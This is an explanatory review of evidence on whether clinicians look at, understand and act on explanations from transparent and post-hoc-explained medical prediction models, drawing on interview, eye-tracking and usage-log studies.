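# Do clinicians use the explanations of transparent medical models? The evidence and what it means for interpretability in medicine

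## What is a transparent clinical model, and what are its explanations meant to do?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient, such as a percentage risk of sepsis or a mark on a mammogram where there may be a tumour. Some of these tools use a few rules that a doctor could work through on paper. Others use machine learning, in which a program fits a model to the records of past patients, and the resulting model is often too complicated for anyone to follow. Interpretability means whatever makes a model's workings understandable to people. Researchers who work on it usually call their field explainable AI, and they often use medicine as an example because a doctor who acts on a bad prediction can harm a patient and is held responsible for it.

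The usual defence of interpretability in medicine is that a doctor who sees how a model reached its output can judge whether to trust, correct or overrule it. This assumes that the doctor reads the explanation. Several researchers who tested this found that clinicians paid little attention to explanations, or that the explanations had little effect. Their results are easy to misread because they gave clinicians different kinds of explanation and measured different things.

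### Transparent models, black boxes and model cards

A transparent model, also called a "glass-box" or "inherently interpretable" model, is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can read and repeat. Common types are point scores, short decision trees and small regressions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, set a strict standard under which a person should be able to use the input data and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He added that not every regression or decision tree meets this standard, since one with a huge number of terms or very deep branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, as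 a reason to keep such models short.

According to Rudin, physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems in which each finding is worth a whole number of points and the total corresponds to a risk. Many hospitals use early warning scores of this kind. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) observe in *What Clinicians Want* that people do not regard these scores as opaque or as needing a separate explanation.

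A black-box model is one too complex for a person to follow from input to output, such as a deep neural network. Rudin also counts models that a company keeps secret, however simple they are. Developers therefore often attach a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account, produced afterwards, of why the model gave a particular output. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction; the best-known method is SHAP. For images, the explanation is more often a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture most affected the output.

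Post-hoc explanations may not match what the model computed. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any post-hoc explanation needed alongside the black box must be wrong in some cases. It may still be right for a given patient, but the clinician has no way of telling. Saliency maps also show which parts of an image the network used without showing how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that small changes to the input can alter a post-hoc explanation, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Lipton is more favourable to post-hoc explanations, arguing that a diagnostic model that points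 to similar past cases may help a doctor without revealing anything about its inner workings.

A model card describes a model as a whole. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page record of who built the model, what it is and isn't for, how they tested it and how well it performed for different groups of people. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a one-page version for clinicians, the "Model Facts" label. Its example, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, or on a patient who has already had a first episode of sepsis. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) calls such documents "nutrition labels". They are not yet widely used, according to *Requirements and key factors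 for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a qualitative study from a European network.

A model card is the same for every patient. A black box can have an excellent card and a fully transparent score can have none, so a clinician who asks for "transparency" could be asking for documentation about the model or for a model whose workings they can see.

### A worked example

The following score is an invention and has no clinical standing. Suppose it estimates the chance that a patient with an infection will die in hospital, using three yes-or-no findings. One of them is raised lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The score works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of death:

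log-odds = −4.0 + 1.0 (age over 75) + 1.5 (raised lactate) + 0.8 (low blood pressure)

A patient with none of the findings stays at −4.0, a risk of about 2%. A patient with all of them comes to −4.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7. Raising *e* to the power −0.7 gives odds of 0.50, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.50 / 1.50) gives a probability of about 33%.

Now suppose the doctor knows that the lactate sample was faulty because the tube sat too long before it reached the laboratory. The model's inputs don't record the fault, but a transparent model should let her check how much it matters. She reads the terms, finds the 1.5 for lactate and removes it. The log-odds fall to −2.2, the odds to 0.11 and the risk to about 10%. That figure assumes the patient's true lactate is normal, so until a fresh sample comes back, the right figure lies somewhere between 10% and 33%. But she has learned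 that the alarming estimate depends largely on one doubtful reading, and that the test is worth repeating before she does anything drastic.

A model card could tell her that the model uses lactate and how accurate the model is in general, but not what lactate did to this patient's figure. A SHAP display would come closer. As Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) explain in *Clinicians' Voice*, an interview study with Dutch clinicians, SHAP counts up or down from the average prediction. If one patient in five in the hospital's data had raised lactate, SHAP would give this patient's lactate a share of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, because the average already includes the other 0.3. A doctor who subtracted 1.2 to find the risk without raised lactate would get 13%, which is too high because it still includes that 0.3. The error hardly matters in a score this simple, but it could be large in a black box, where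 the effect of lactate may depend on a dozen other inputs, and the display would not show the error.

The doctor could also get to the 10% with software that lets her retype the lactate value and run the model again. This works for a black box too, but she would still need some reason to suspect that lactate mattered.

### Four claims about what explanations do

People who want explanations in medicine tend to make four separate claims at once, and evidence for one may not support the others.

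Developers most readily claim that clinicians will adopt a model they can understand and ignore one they cannot. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024) designed a chest X-ray tool with physicians in Montreal and expected that building in explanations this way would increase uptake. Tonekaboni and colleagues point to pilots of models for cardiac arrest and sepsis, where uptake proved harder than anticipated. Lipton doubts that explanations are the remedy. He argues that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, good accuracy figures should be enough to supply it, without interpretability. Philosophers of medicine still disagree on this point.

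Explanations are also meant to help people catch errors. The faulty lactate sample is an error in the input, but a model can also have learned something false or dangerous. In the standard example, which Sendak and colleagues retell, a team at Microsoft Research described in 2015 a model that predicted death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Because the asthma pattern is the same for every patient, one careful person can find it once, before anybody installs the model, whereas the bad sample concerns one patient on one night and only the clinician who is there can catch it.

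Explanations should also let clinicians combine the model's output with their own knowledge, even when the model is correct. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American judges use to gauge whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves. With a black box, they cannot tell how much to adjust the score, and may not even know that the factor is missing. A doctor may also count a factor twice, for example if she is worried by a patient's low blood pressure and cannot see that the invented score has already added 0.8 for it.

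The remaining claim is that explanations let clinicians answer for their decisions. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, who saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Some laws make a related assumption, that clinicians will review the basis for a recommendation. An explanation could help clinicians account for their decisions even if it never changed any of them.

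The claims can conflict, because an explanation that encourages adoption may not help clinicians catch errors. Sánchez warns that a persuasive post-hoc explanation may raise trust without making the clinician better at telling correct output from incorrect.

### The steps of use

An explanation can help a patient only if a clinician sees it and acts on it. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* (Bowden and Coiera, 2017) describes this dependence for a different technology, the shared electronic records that let an emergency doctor see an unfamiliar patient's medical history. In its "information value chain", the clinician interacts with the system, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a test, which may then change the outcome. Each stage is necessary for the next but doesn't guarantee it. In one English evaluation covered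 by the review, most encounters did not reach even the first stage. Staff at out-of-hours and walk-in centres opened the shared record in 4% of all encounters, and in only 21% of those where the patient had one. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) applies the same chain to predictive models in intensive care. It gives the hypothetical example of a near-perfect warning that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The warning arrives when the team is already watching that patient closely and has nothing further to do.

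For explanations the chain looks like this, with the lactate example carried through it:

| Step | What happens | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The software can display the score's terms | Inspecting the software |
| Opened | The doctor clicks to display them | Usage records |
| Looked at | Her eyes reach the lactate line | Eye tracking |
| Understood | She grasps that lactate added 1.5 | Questions afterwards |
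| Acted on | She discounts the reading and repeats the test | Decisions with and without the explanation |
| Better decision | The patient gets the right level of care | Comparison with a correct answer, or patients' outcomes |

Failures compound across the steps. If the terms were always available and each of the five later steps succeeded 80% of the time (again, invented figures), only about a third of explanations would lead to a better decision.

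A study that measures one step is therefore weak evidence about the others. Usage records can show that doctors opened a panel, but not whether they understood it. If explanations made no difference to decisions in an experiment, the doctors may have ignored them, misread them, or read them correctly and learned nothing new. A panel of reasons beside a number might also reassure a doctor who never looks at it closely.

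### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Reliance is a behaviour, how far a person's decision moves towards the model's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

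Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Neither trust nor simple agreement with the model measures appropriate reliance. A doctor who accepts all of a model's answers in 100 cases, 80 of them correct, scores 80%, which may well be better than she would have done alone, but she catches none of the 20 errors. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but the participants in 20 of them were novices, so these studies provide little evidence about how doctors behave.

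Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that it can even lead clinicians to reverse a correct decision. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than those of any system in clinical use, so the size of the drop is not a guide to ordinary practice.

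## Do clinicians look inside a transparent model when they are given one?

Researchers have seldom checked whether clinicians look inside a transparent model when they are given one. Several teams have given clinicians such a model, but they mostly displayed an explanation and asked clinicians to rate it or answer questions about it. The answers show whether clinicians liked the explanation or could follow it, but not whether they would have read it without being asked.

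*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring directly whether clinicians look inside a model. It timed two doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and inferred which parts clinicians had skipped. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested comprehension. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) looked for effects on trust and decisions.

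| Study | Transparent model | Clinicians and task | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergomi and colleagues | Bayesian network | 10 doctors; admit Covid-19 patients or send them home | Ratings and agreement; viewing time for two doctors |
| Babakov and colleagues | Decision tree | 11 practitioners; diagnose liver disease in written cases | Ratings, diagnoses and comments |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Additive model | 12 doctors; review eight parts of the model | Correct answers, confidence, which parts to keep |
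| Kyrimi and colleagues | Bayesian network | 16 clinicians; judge clotting problems in trauma cases | Trust, assessments, planned actions |

None of these teams used a point score, the kind of transparent model already common in hospitals. A nurse who adds up an early warning score by hand has to read the model to use it. When software calculates the score, she can use the total without looking at the points that produced it.

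Bayesian networks also only partly fit the definition of a transparent model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Anyone can inspect the tables, but few could repeat the network's calculation by hand once a dozen variables are connected. Babakov and colleagues note that some researchers call them "gray-box" models for this reason.

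### Two doctors and a Bayesian network

The hospital in Pavia had two models for predicting whether a Covid-19 patient needed admission, a Bayesian network and a black box. The researchers supplied two post-hoc explanations for the black box, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree that a method called AraucanaXAI builds around the individual patient. Ten doctors, half from emergency medicine and half from infectious diseases, watched a training video and then worked through ten real cases each. For every case they saw the patient's data, the Bayesian network's explanation and both post-hoc explanations, and rated whether each explanation was easy to understand and helped them decide.

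The network came last on both counts. Orłowska's (2024) master's thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, reports that when asked in the survey which explanation best suited the case, the emergency doctors picked the network about one time in five and the infectious disease specialists almost never did.

Two of the ten doctors thought aloud while the researchers timed them. Each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, between 20 and 30 seconds on the network and more than 30 on the AraucanaXAI tree. These timings don't support Bergomi and colleagues' statement that the network "is often skipped" because it was hard to understand, since both doctors spent longer on it than on the SHAP chart. They may have skipped it in a few cases, but their remarks sound more like struggling than skipping. One doctor worked through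 the weights on the diagram, agreed with the prediction, and said that he found a table easier to follow than the network's "buttons, lines, arrows". The other said she would have to take a course, and the experimenter reassured her that almost everyone had had the same problem.

Two volunteers are too few to estimate how long clinicians in general look at a Bayesian network. Thinking aloud also slows people down. And unlike doctors on shift, both volunteers had to look at the network at least briefly, because the survey required them to rate it in every case.

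The survey times in Orłowska's thesis may be more revealing. The ten doctors took between 6 and 85 minutes to complete ten cases. The fastest averaged 36 seconds a case to take in the patient's data, look at three explanations and answer eight questions. The doctors who thought aloud needed over a minute for the explanations alone, so the fastest doctor cannot have read much of the network or the rest of the survey.

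Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. The doctors still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. In Orłowska's breakdown, they accepted 47 of the 50 correct predictions they saw and 39 of the 50 wrong ones.

This is weaker evidence that nobody used the explanations than it looks, because the survey asked about agreement only once per case, after the doctor had seen all three, and never asked for the doctor's own opinion beforehand. We therefore can't tell how much the network contributed to the 86%, or whether the doctors ignored the explanations or read them and found them convincing. The doctors also saw their five correct predictions first, which may have taught them to trust the system before the errors began. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient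 during the pandemic, and the interviews suggest that many of these patients were borderline cases, where agreeing with the model is less of a lapse.

### Reading the names and skipping the numbers

Babakov and colleagues trained models to detect nonalcoholic steatohepatitis, an inflamed form of fatty liver disease for which biopsy is the most accurate test. They compared a decision tree with a random forest, which combines many trees and is too large for anyone to follow. The decision tree was ten levels deep and could have up to 1,024 end points, although each patient follows a single path through at most ten questions.

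The clinicians saw each prediction without an explanation, gave a diagnosis, and then saw the prediction again with an explanation. Both models' explanations included the same table of patient data, a SHAP-based plot and a few lines of text about what raised or lowered the risk. They differed only in the text, which gave each factor's name and value for the forest and added the cut-offs on the patient's path for the tree. In one illustration, the tree's text describes HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as "greater than 4% and less than 7%".

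Many of these cut-offs made little clinical sense. The range in the illustration includes healthy people as well as some with diabetes, and the researchers found cut-offs for platelets, total protein and a liver enzyme that bore little relation to the values doctors use. No participant questioned any of them, though some objected to the order of the factors, and one could not see why albumin came first and LDL cholesterol third. Babakov and colleagues infer that the clinicians read the factors' names and whether each raised or lowered the risk, but paid no particular attention to the numbers, which were the one part of the display that only the transparent model could provide.

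This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the absence of comments. Nobody asked the participants about the cut-offs, and a busy doctor who noticed an odd one might not have written a comment. Asking a few questions afterwards about what the text had said would have been a much better test.

The clinicians rated the explanations on five statements, such as that the explanation made medical sense or helped them judge whether the prediction was correct. The two models' scores did not differ significantly on any statement, but there were only 10 ratings for the tree and 14 for the forest, so the researchers could have detected only a large difference. They recommend the forest because it was more accurate (75% against 68%) and clinicians rated its explanations no worse. The second reason is weaker than the first because there were so few ratings.

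The study started with 15 participants. The researchers dropped four who had given similar answers to all the rating questions on each page, usually in under 20 seconds. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to collect considered ratings, but they may be the study's most useful evidence on whether clinicians read explanations, because it means that more than a quarter of the volunteers apparently clicked through without reading. The volunteers were unpaid and no patient depended on their answers, so this is weak evidence of how often doctors would do the same at work.

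Interviews about a real risk calculator also suggest that clinicians judge a model by its variables. *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* covers the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk of surgery for patients with cirrhosis. One clinician felt they understood the model and added that it "includes the variables that I think would be relevant". Another wanted to know how its makers had developed it and in which populations, as a model card would describe. Neither clinician mentioned the model's weights. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated a simple linear approximation of a neural network as the least useful evidence about it. They rated information about the methodology nearly as highly as details of the data set. However, the approximation was a post-hoc explanation, and doctors might treat the weights of a linear model differently.

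A readable score may still make people feel that they understand. In *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making* (2020), physicians rated a diabetes model higher on understanding when they also saw FINDRISK, a standard point score for diabetes risk. We can't tell from this rating whether they followed the points or just liked seeing something familiar.

### Can doctors read the workings when they have to?

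If doctors do skip the numbers, it may be because they can't interpret them. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this with an additive model that estimated the risk that an intensive care patient would die in hospital. The model resembles a point score, with curves in place of fixed weights. To see what a patient's respiratory rate adds to the risk, the doctor finds the rate on the horizontal axis and reads off the height of the curve. Some pairs of variables have a coloured map instead, and the prediction is the sum of all these contributions.

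Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of Münster University Hospital watched a ten-minute video and then reviewed eight of the model's 68 curves and maps. The researchers had picked four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors correctly judged 83% of statements about them, such as that 35 breaths a minute carries a lower risk than 30. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give a score of about 50%, so 83% is roughly what people would score if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Specialists did best, with 89%, and doctors still in training scored 78%. Scores differed little between curves that agreed with medical knowledge and those that contradicted it.

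The doctors also had to decide which of the eight curves they would keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected it to be low. They think some doctors kept most of the curves and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. Two doctors could therefore read the same curve correctly and still disagree about whether to keep it.

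Making the model short enough to review also made it slightly less accurate. With all 714 available inputs, a model of this type would have more than 250,000 maps of pairs of variables. The researchers cut the inputs to 34, each with its own curve, and kept 34 of the maps. The probability that the model would rank a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived fell from about 87% to 85%. The remaining 68 curves and maps are still far more than a doctor could look through for each patient, but the researchers intended doctors to check the model only once, before anyone used it.

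The Münster results show that most doctors can read a model of this kind after ten minutes of instruction. But the study could not measure how often doctors would choose to read one, because completing the questionnaire required looking at the curves.

### When the explanation appears automatically

Kyrimi and colleagues displayed the explanation alongside the prediction, so clinicians did not choose whether to see it. Their Bayesian network predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly, from what doctors know within ten minutes of a trauma patient's arrival. The written explanation has three levels of detail. The first lists the findings that raise or lower the risk, in order of importance. The second describes what these findings imply about things the doctor cannot observe directly, such as how much oxygen is reaching the tissues. The third describes how each finding affects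 those estimates.

Sixteen clinicians assessed ten real cases and wrote down what they would do next. They then saw the network's predictions for all ten, with explanations for half of them. The explanations had no detectable effect on their trust in the predictions (the p-value was 0.82, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05). Clinicians also didn't find predictions with explanations more useful for confirming or revising their assessments. Their planned actions were the same before and after they saw the model's output.

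One result did favour the explanation. For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation gave higher assessments of the problem than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). But the researchers made five such comparisons, and five independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong more than a fifth of the time even if the explanation had no effect. The researchers describe the study as a pilot.

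The comments show that some clinicians read closely. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the beginning and only "partially supporting" at the third level. Another asked whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against the diagnosis and 4.6 in favour of it. Nobody asked Babakov and colleagues that kind of question about a cut-off. Most clinicians liked the short list at the start and found the third level too complicated.

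Even the careful readers saw only a summary of the network. To keep the text short and quick to produce, the software selects findings by removing each one and measuring how much the prediction changes. If a patient has two findings and either would be enough to settle the prediction, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the software may leave out both. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk because checking every combination would take too long. Babakov and colleagues also shortened their tree's text, leaving out factors with small SHAP values. In both studies the model was open to inspection, but clinicians received an edited account that could omit something important, which is a common complaint about post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

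### Expert systems and the WHY command

Medical programs could show their workings long before machine learning became common. Expert systems, a major line of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best-known example was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify a bacterium, it searched for rules that could establish the identity, then for the facts those rules required, and prompted the doctor to enter any it could not work out. Two commands, WHY and HOW, displayed the program's actual steps, which a SHAP chart does not do. A doctor prompted to enter whether the organism could grow without oxygen could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. A simplified example of such a rule is that a rod-shaped, gram-negative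 organism that grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*. Typing WHY again showed what that conclusion would be used for. HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion the program had already reached.

Clancey, Davis and Shortliffe, in a chapter that discusses MYCIN's explanations, argued that both experts and non-experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. Many developers of later systems agreed. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people had assumed since MYCIN that every knowledge-based system needed explanations, although no theory explained why users should use them. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, thought the early explanations, which were edited traces of the program's reasoning, helped with debugging the rules but were of limited value to most users.

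Figures for how often doctors typed WHY or HOW are hard to find. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so it left no usage records from ordinary practice. Some later experiments on explanation use involved business tasks such as financial analysis, and their results may not be a good guide to what doctors do with a patient waiting.

There is better evidence on when people consult these explanations than on how often they do. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments, most of them on systems of this kind, in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999). They concluded that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a specific piece of knowledge they need for the problem. Well-designed explanations improved performance and learning. But people appeared not to use them if getting them took "too much" effort, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing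 them automatically where this would not be too intrusive.

They also drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim needs support for the step from evidence to conclusion. On this view, an explanation is more persuasive if it justifies the knowledge behind the advice. A doctor who typed HOW could see which rule MYCIN had applied, but the rule alone gave her no reason to believe it.

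If Gregor and Benbasat are right, an experienced doctor has little reason to look at the explanation when the prediction is what she expected. She might open it for only one patient in fifty and still be using it well, provided that patient's prediction is the one that looks wrong. An overall rate of use would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which predictions had surprised her.

The newer studies were poorly placed to observe this because they had largely removed the anomalies that might have made the explanation worth reading. Kyrimi et al. and Babakov et al. used only cases that their models got right, and Kyrimi et al. add that these almost always matched the clinicians' expectations.

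The Pavia study did include wrong predictions, but the results were ambiguous. One of the two timed doctors spent longer on the patient's data once the wrongly predicted cases began, but neither clearly changed how long they spent on the explanations, and each accepted nine of the ten predictions. They may have neglected the explanations when these could have helped, or they may have seen nothing odd about the predictions and had no reason to look harder. The researchers would have needed to ask the doctors for their own decisions before showing them the model's to know which, and Bergomi and colleagues recommend doing this in future studies.

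## What do eye-tracking and usage records show about attention to explanations?

In a simulation at Imperial College London, doctors committed to a decision before they saw any advice, which avoided one weakness of the Pavia study. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, also measured where the doctors looked instead of relying on the doctors' own accounts. The doctors did look at the explanations, but they did not clearly look at them more when the advice was dangerous. There is much less evidence from the usage records of everyday hospital software. Several hospitals have published how many people use an AI tool, but those figures don't show how often people open the explanations.

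### Eye-tracking in a simulated intensive care unit

Nineteen intensive care doctors, who averaged 3.6 years in the specialty, each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The room held a mannequin they could examine, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and one of the researchers played the nurse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A 60-inch television then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the doses. Glasses fitted with cameras recorded the doctor's gaze throughout.

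The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme over- or underdoses. The researchers based the explanations on types used with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions tend to lead to good outcomes.

| Explanation | What it displayed | Gaze compared with chance |
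|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The three past examples that most influenced the recommendation | 6.1 times |
| Predicted mortality | How a change of dose would alter the short-term risk of death | 5.3 times |
| Comparison with alternatives | A description of how much better the recommended dose was than other doses | 4.2 times |
| Feature importance | The five inputs that contributed most | 3.3 times |

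"Chance" here is the share of gaze an area would get if the doctor looked around at random, given how much of the view it filled. The paper chart got 1.6 times its chance share and the monitor got 12.5 times. So the doctors didn't ignore the explanations, but chance is a low standard because random gaze would often land on a wall.

Nagendran and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether doctors looked more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, as they might if they used the explanations to work out what was wrong. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen as a whole drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference of 37%. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. The researchers attribute almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself.

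But 94 is 25% more than 75, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people consult explanations when they notice an anomaly. If so, attention should increase, but this experiment neither confirms nor contradicts their conclusion.

The doctors also had little to gain from looking harder, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A careful reader might have noticed that the explanations didn't justify a huge dose, but the researchers had put nothing in them to expose the error. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether doctors would study an explanation that did include something to help them spot the error.

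The glasses also recorded blinking, which usually slows when people concentrate. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its explanations, and 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, the monitor and the patient. They may have looked at the AI material more casually, or they may have blinked more because it always came at the end of a case, when most of the hard thinking was over.

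After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. Ratings did not correlate with fixations for any of the four types of explanation. The training examples got the most gaze for their size but the lowest rating, 1.4. They were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart. The same group had already found in a 2023 prescribing experiment that such ratings were a poor guide to what doctors did. Researchers therefore can't use ratings alone to judge whether clinicians would look at an explanation, or gaze time to judge whether they found it useful.

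### Rejecting bad advice without studying the reasons

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the doctors decided in the same experiment. The experiment had 38 participants, and the eye-tracking paper covers the 19 whose gaze the glasses could track properly, so the two papers are not independent evidence. About a third of those 19 doctors were senior, compared with just over half of the full group.

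At the end of each case, the doctors decided whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. In the paper's abstract, the rejection rates are 92% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion and the 29% does not. The rates for stopping a recommendation outright are 83% and 29%.

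Doctors could reject the unsafe advice without studying the explanations because the dose itself looked wrong. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, so they could compare the two. In one case the unsafe advice was to sharply increase a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. In the eye-tracking paper, doctors' noradrenaline doses before they saw the advice differed from the group average by about 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The unsafe recommendations differed from the doctors' final doses by an average of 0.30, more than seven times as much.

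The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a lack of any outward attempt to "debug" the recommendation. Another possibility is that the doctors remembered what they had read a few minutes earlier. They did want a second opinion more often after seeing unsafe advice (57% of cases) than before seeing any advice (40%).

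An explanation would have been most useful when a doctor let unsafe advice through. Doctors failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in only about six of those cases they also didn't ask for a senior opinion. These cases are too few to show whether reading the explanations made a difference. The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses and accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. A dose only somewhat too high would have been harder to spot, and the doctor would have had less reason to suspect that the explanation was worth reading.

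### An explanation that sent people back to the image

Eye-tracking has also produced a more favourable result. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recruited 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They received AI advice on each X-ray, and it was wrong for six of the 24. Half the participants could click "View evidence" to open a card describing where on the X-ray to look and what signs to look for.

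When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card available switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds against 4.3. Everyone saw the same images, so harder images can't account for the difference.

The card was more like a checklist than an explanation of a model's calculation. There was no calculation to explain, because the researchers had written the advice in advance, as at Imperial. But the card directed people who had not yet made up their minds to evidence that could settle the question. The Imperial doctors had already assessed the patient and chosen a dose. This could explain why the card led to more checking and the Imperial explanations did not clearly do so.

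The extra looking did not help much. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Han and colleagues do not count this difference as evidence of better performance.

Many participants probably never opened the card, even though they were volunteers in an experiment with no other patients waiting. The researchers recorded whether people opened the card or inspected part of the image, for example by zooming in, but combined these actions into one measure. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card accepted it without taking any of these actions in 31.0% of cases and rejected it without taking any in 31.5%. They rejected it after at least one such action in 25.0%. Since they took no action in 62.5% of these cases, they can have opened the card in at most 37.5%.

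### Usage records from working hospitals

It is hard to find published figures on how often clinicians hover over, click or open the factors behind a prediction, although hospital software can log every click, which should make this easier to measure than eye movements. Most of the available counts measure whether anyone saw the prediction, not whether they went on to open the explanation.

*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a risk score built into a live record system. Over three weeks in May and June 2020, the system displayed scores in 1,122 patient lists, and clinicians opened summary reports on individual patients 3,374 times. The reports were for reviewing a patient's data, so a clinician might have opened one for something other than the score. Openings fell during this period, possibly because the hospital had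 fewer Covid-19 patients, but declining interest would also lower a raw count.

Newer tools built on large language models answer questions about a patient's record or the medical literature, and often cite sources. A citation lets the reader check the answer, though it doesn't reveal how the model produced it. At Duke University's hospitals, a tool called Scout attaches citations to every claim, and clicking one opens a card with the original note or test result. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users ran over 11 months. The log links each task to a user, a patient, a response and a set of citations. The paper's main results cover how many people used Scout, how many came back and what it cost to run. Citations were widely available, but these figures don't show whether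 users opened them.

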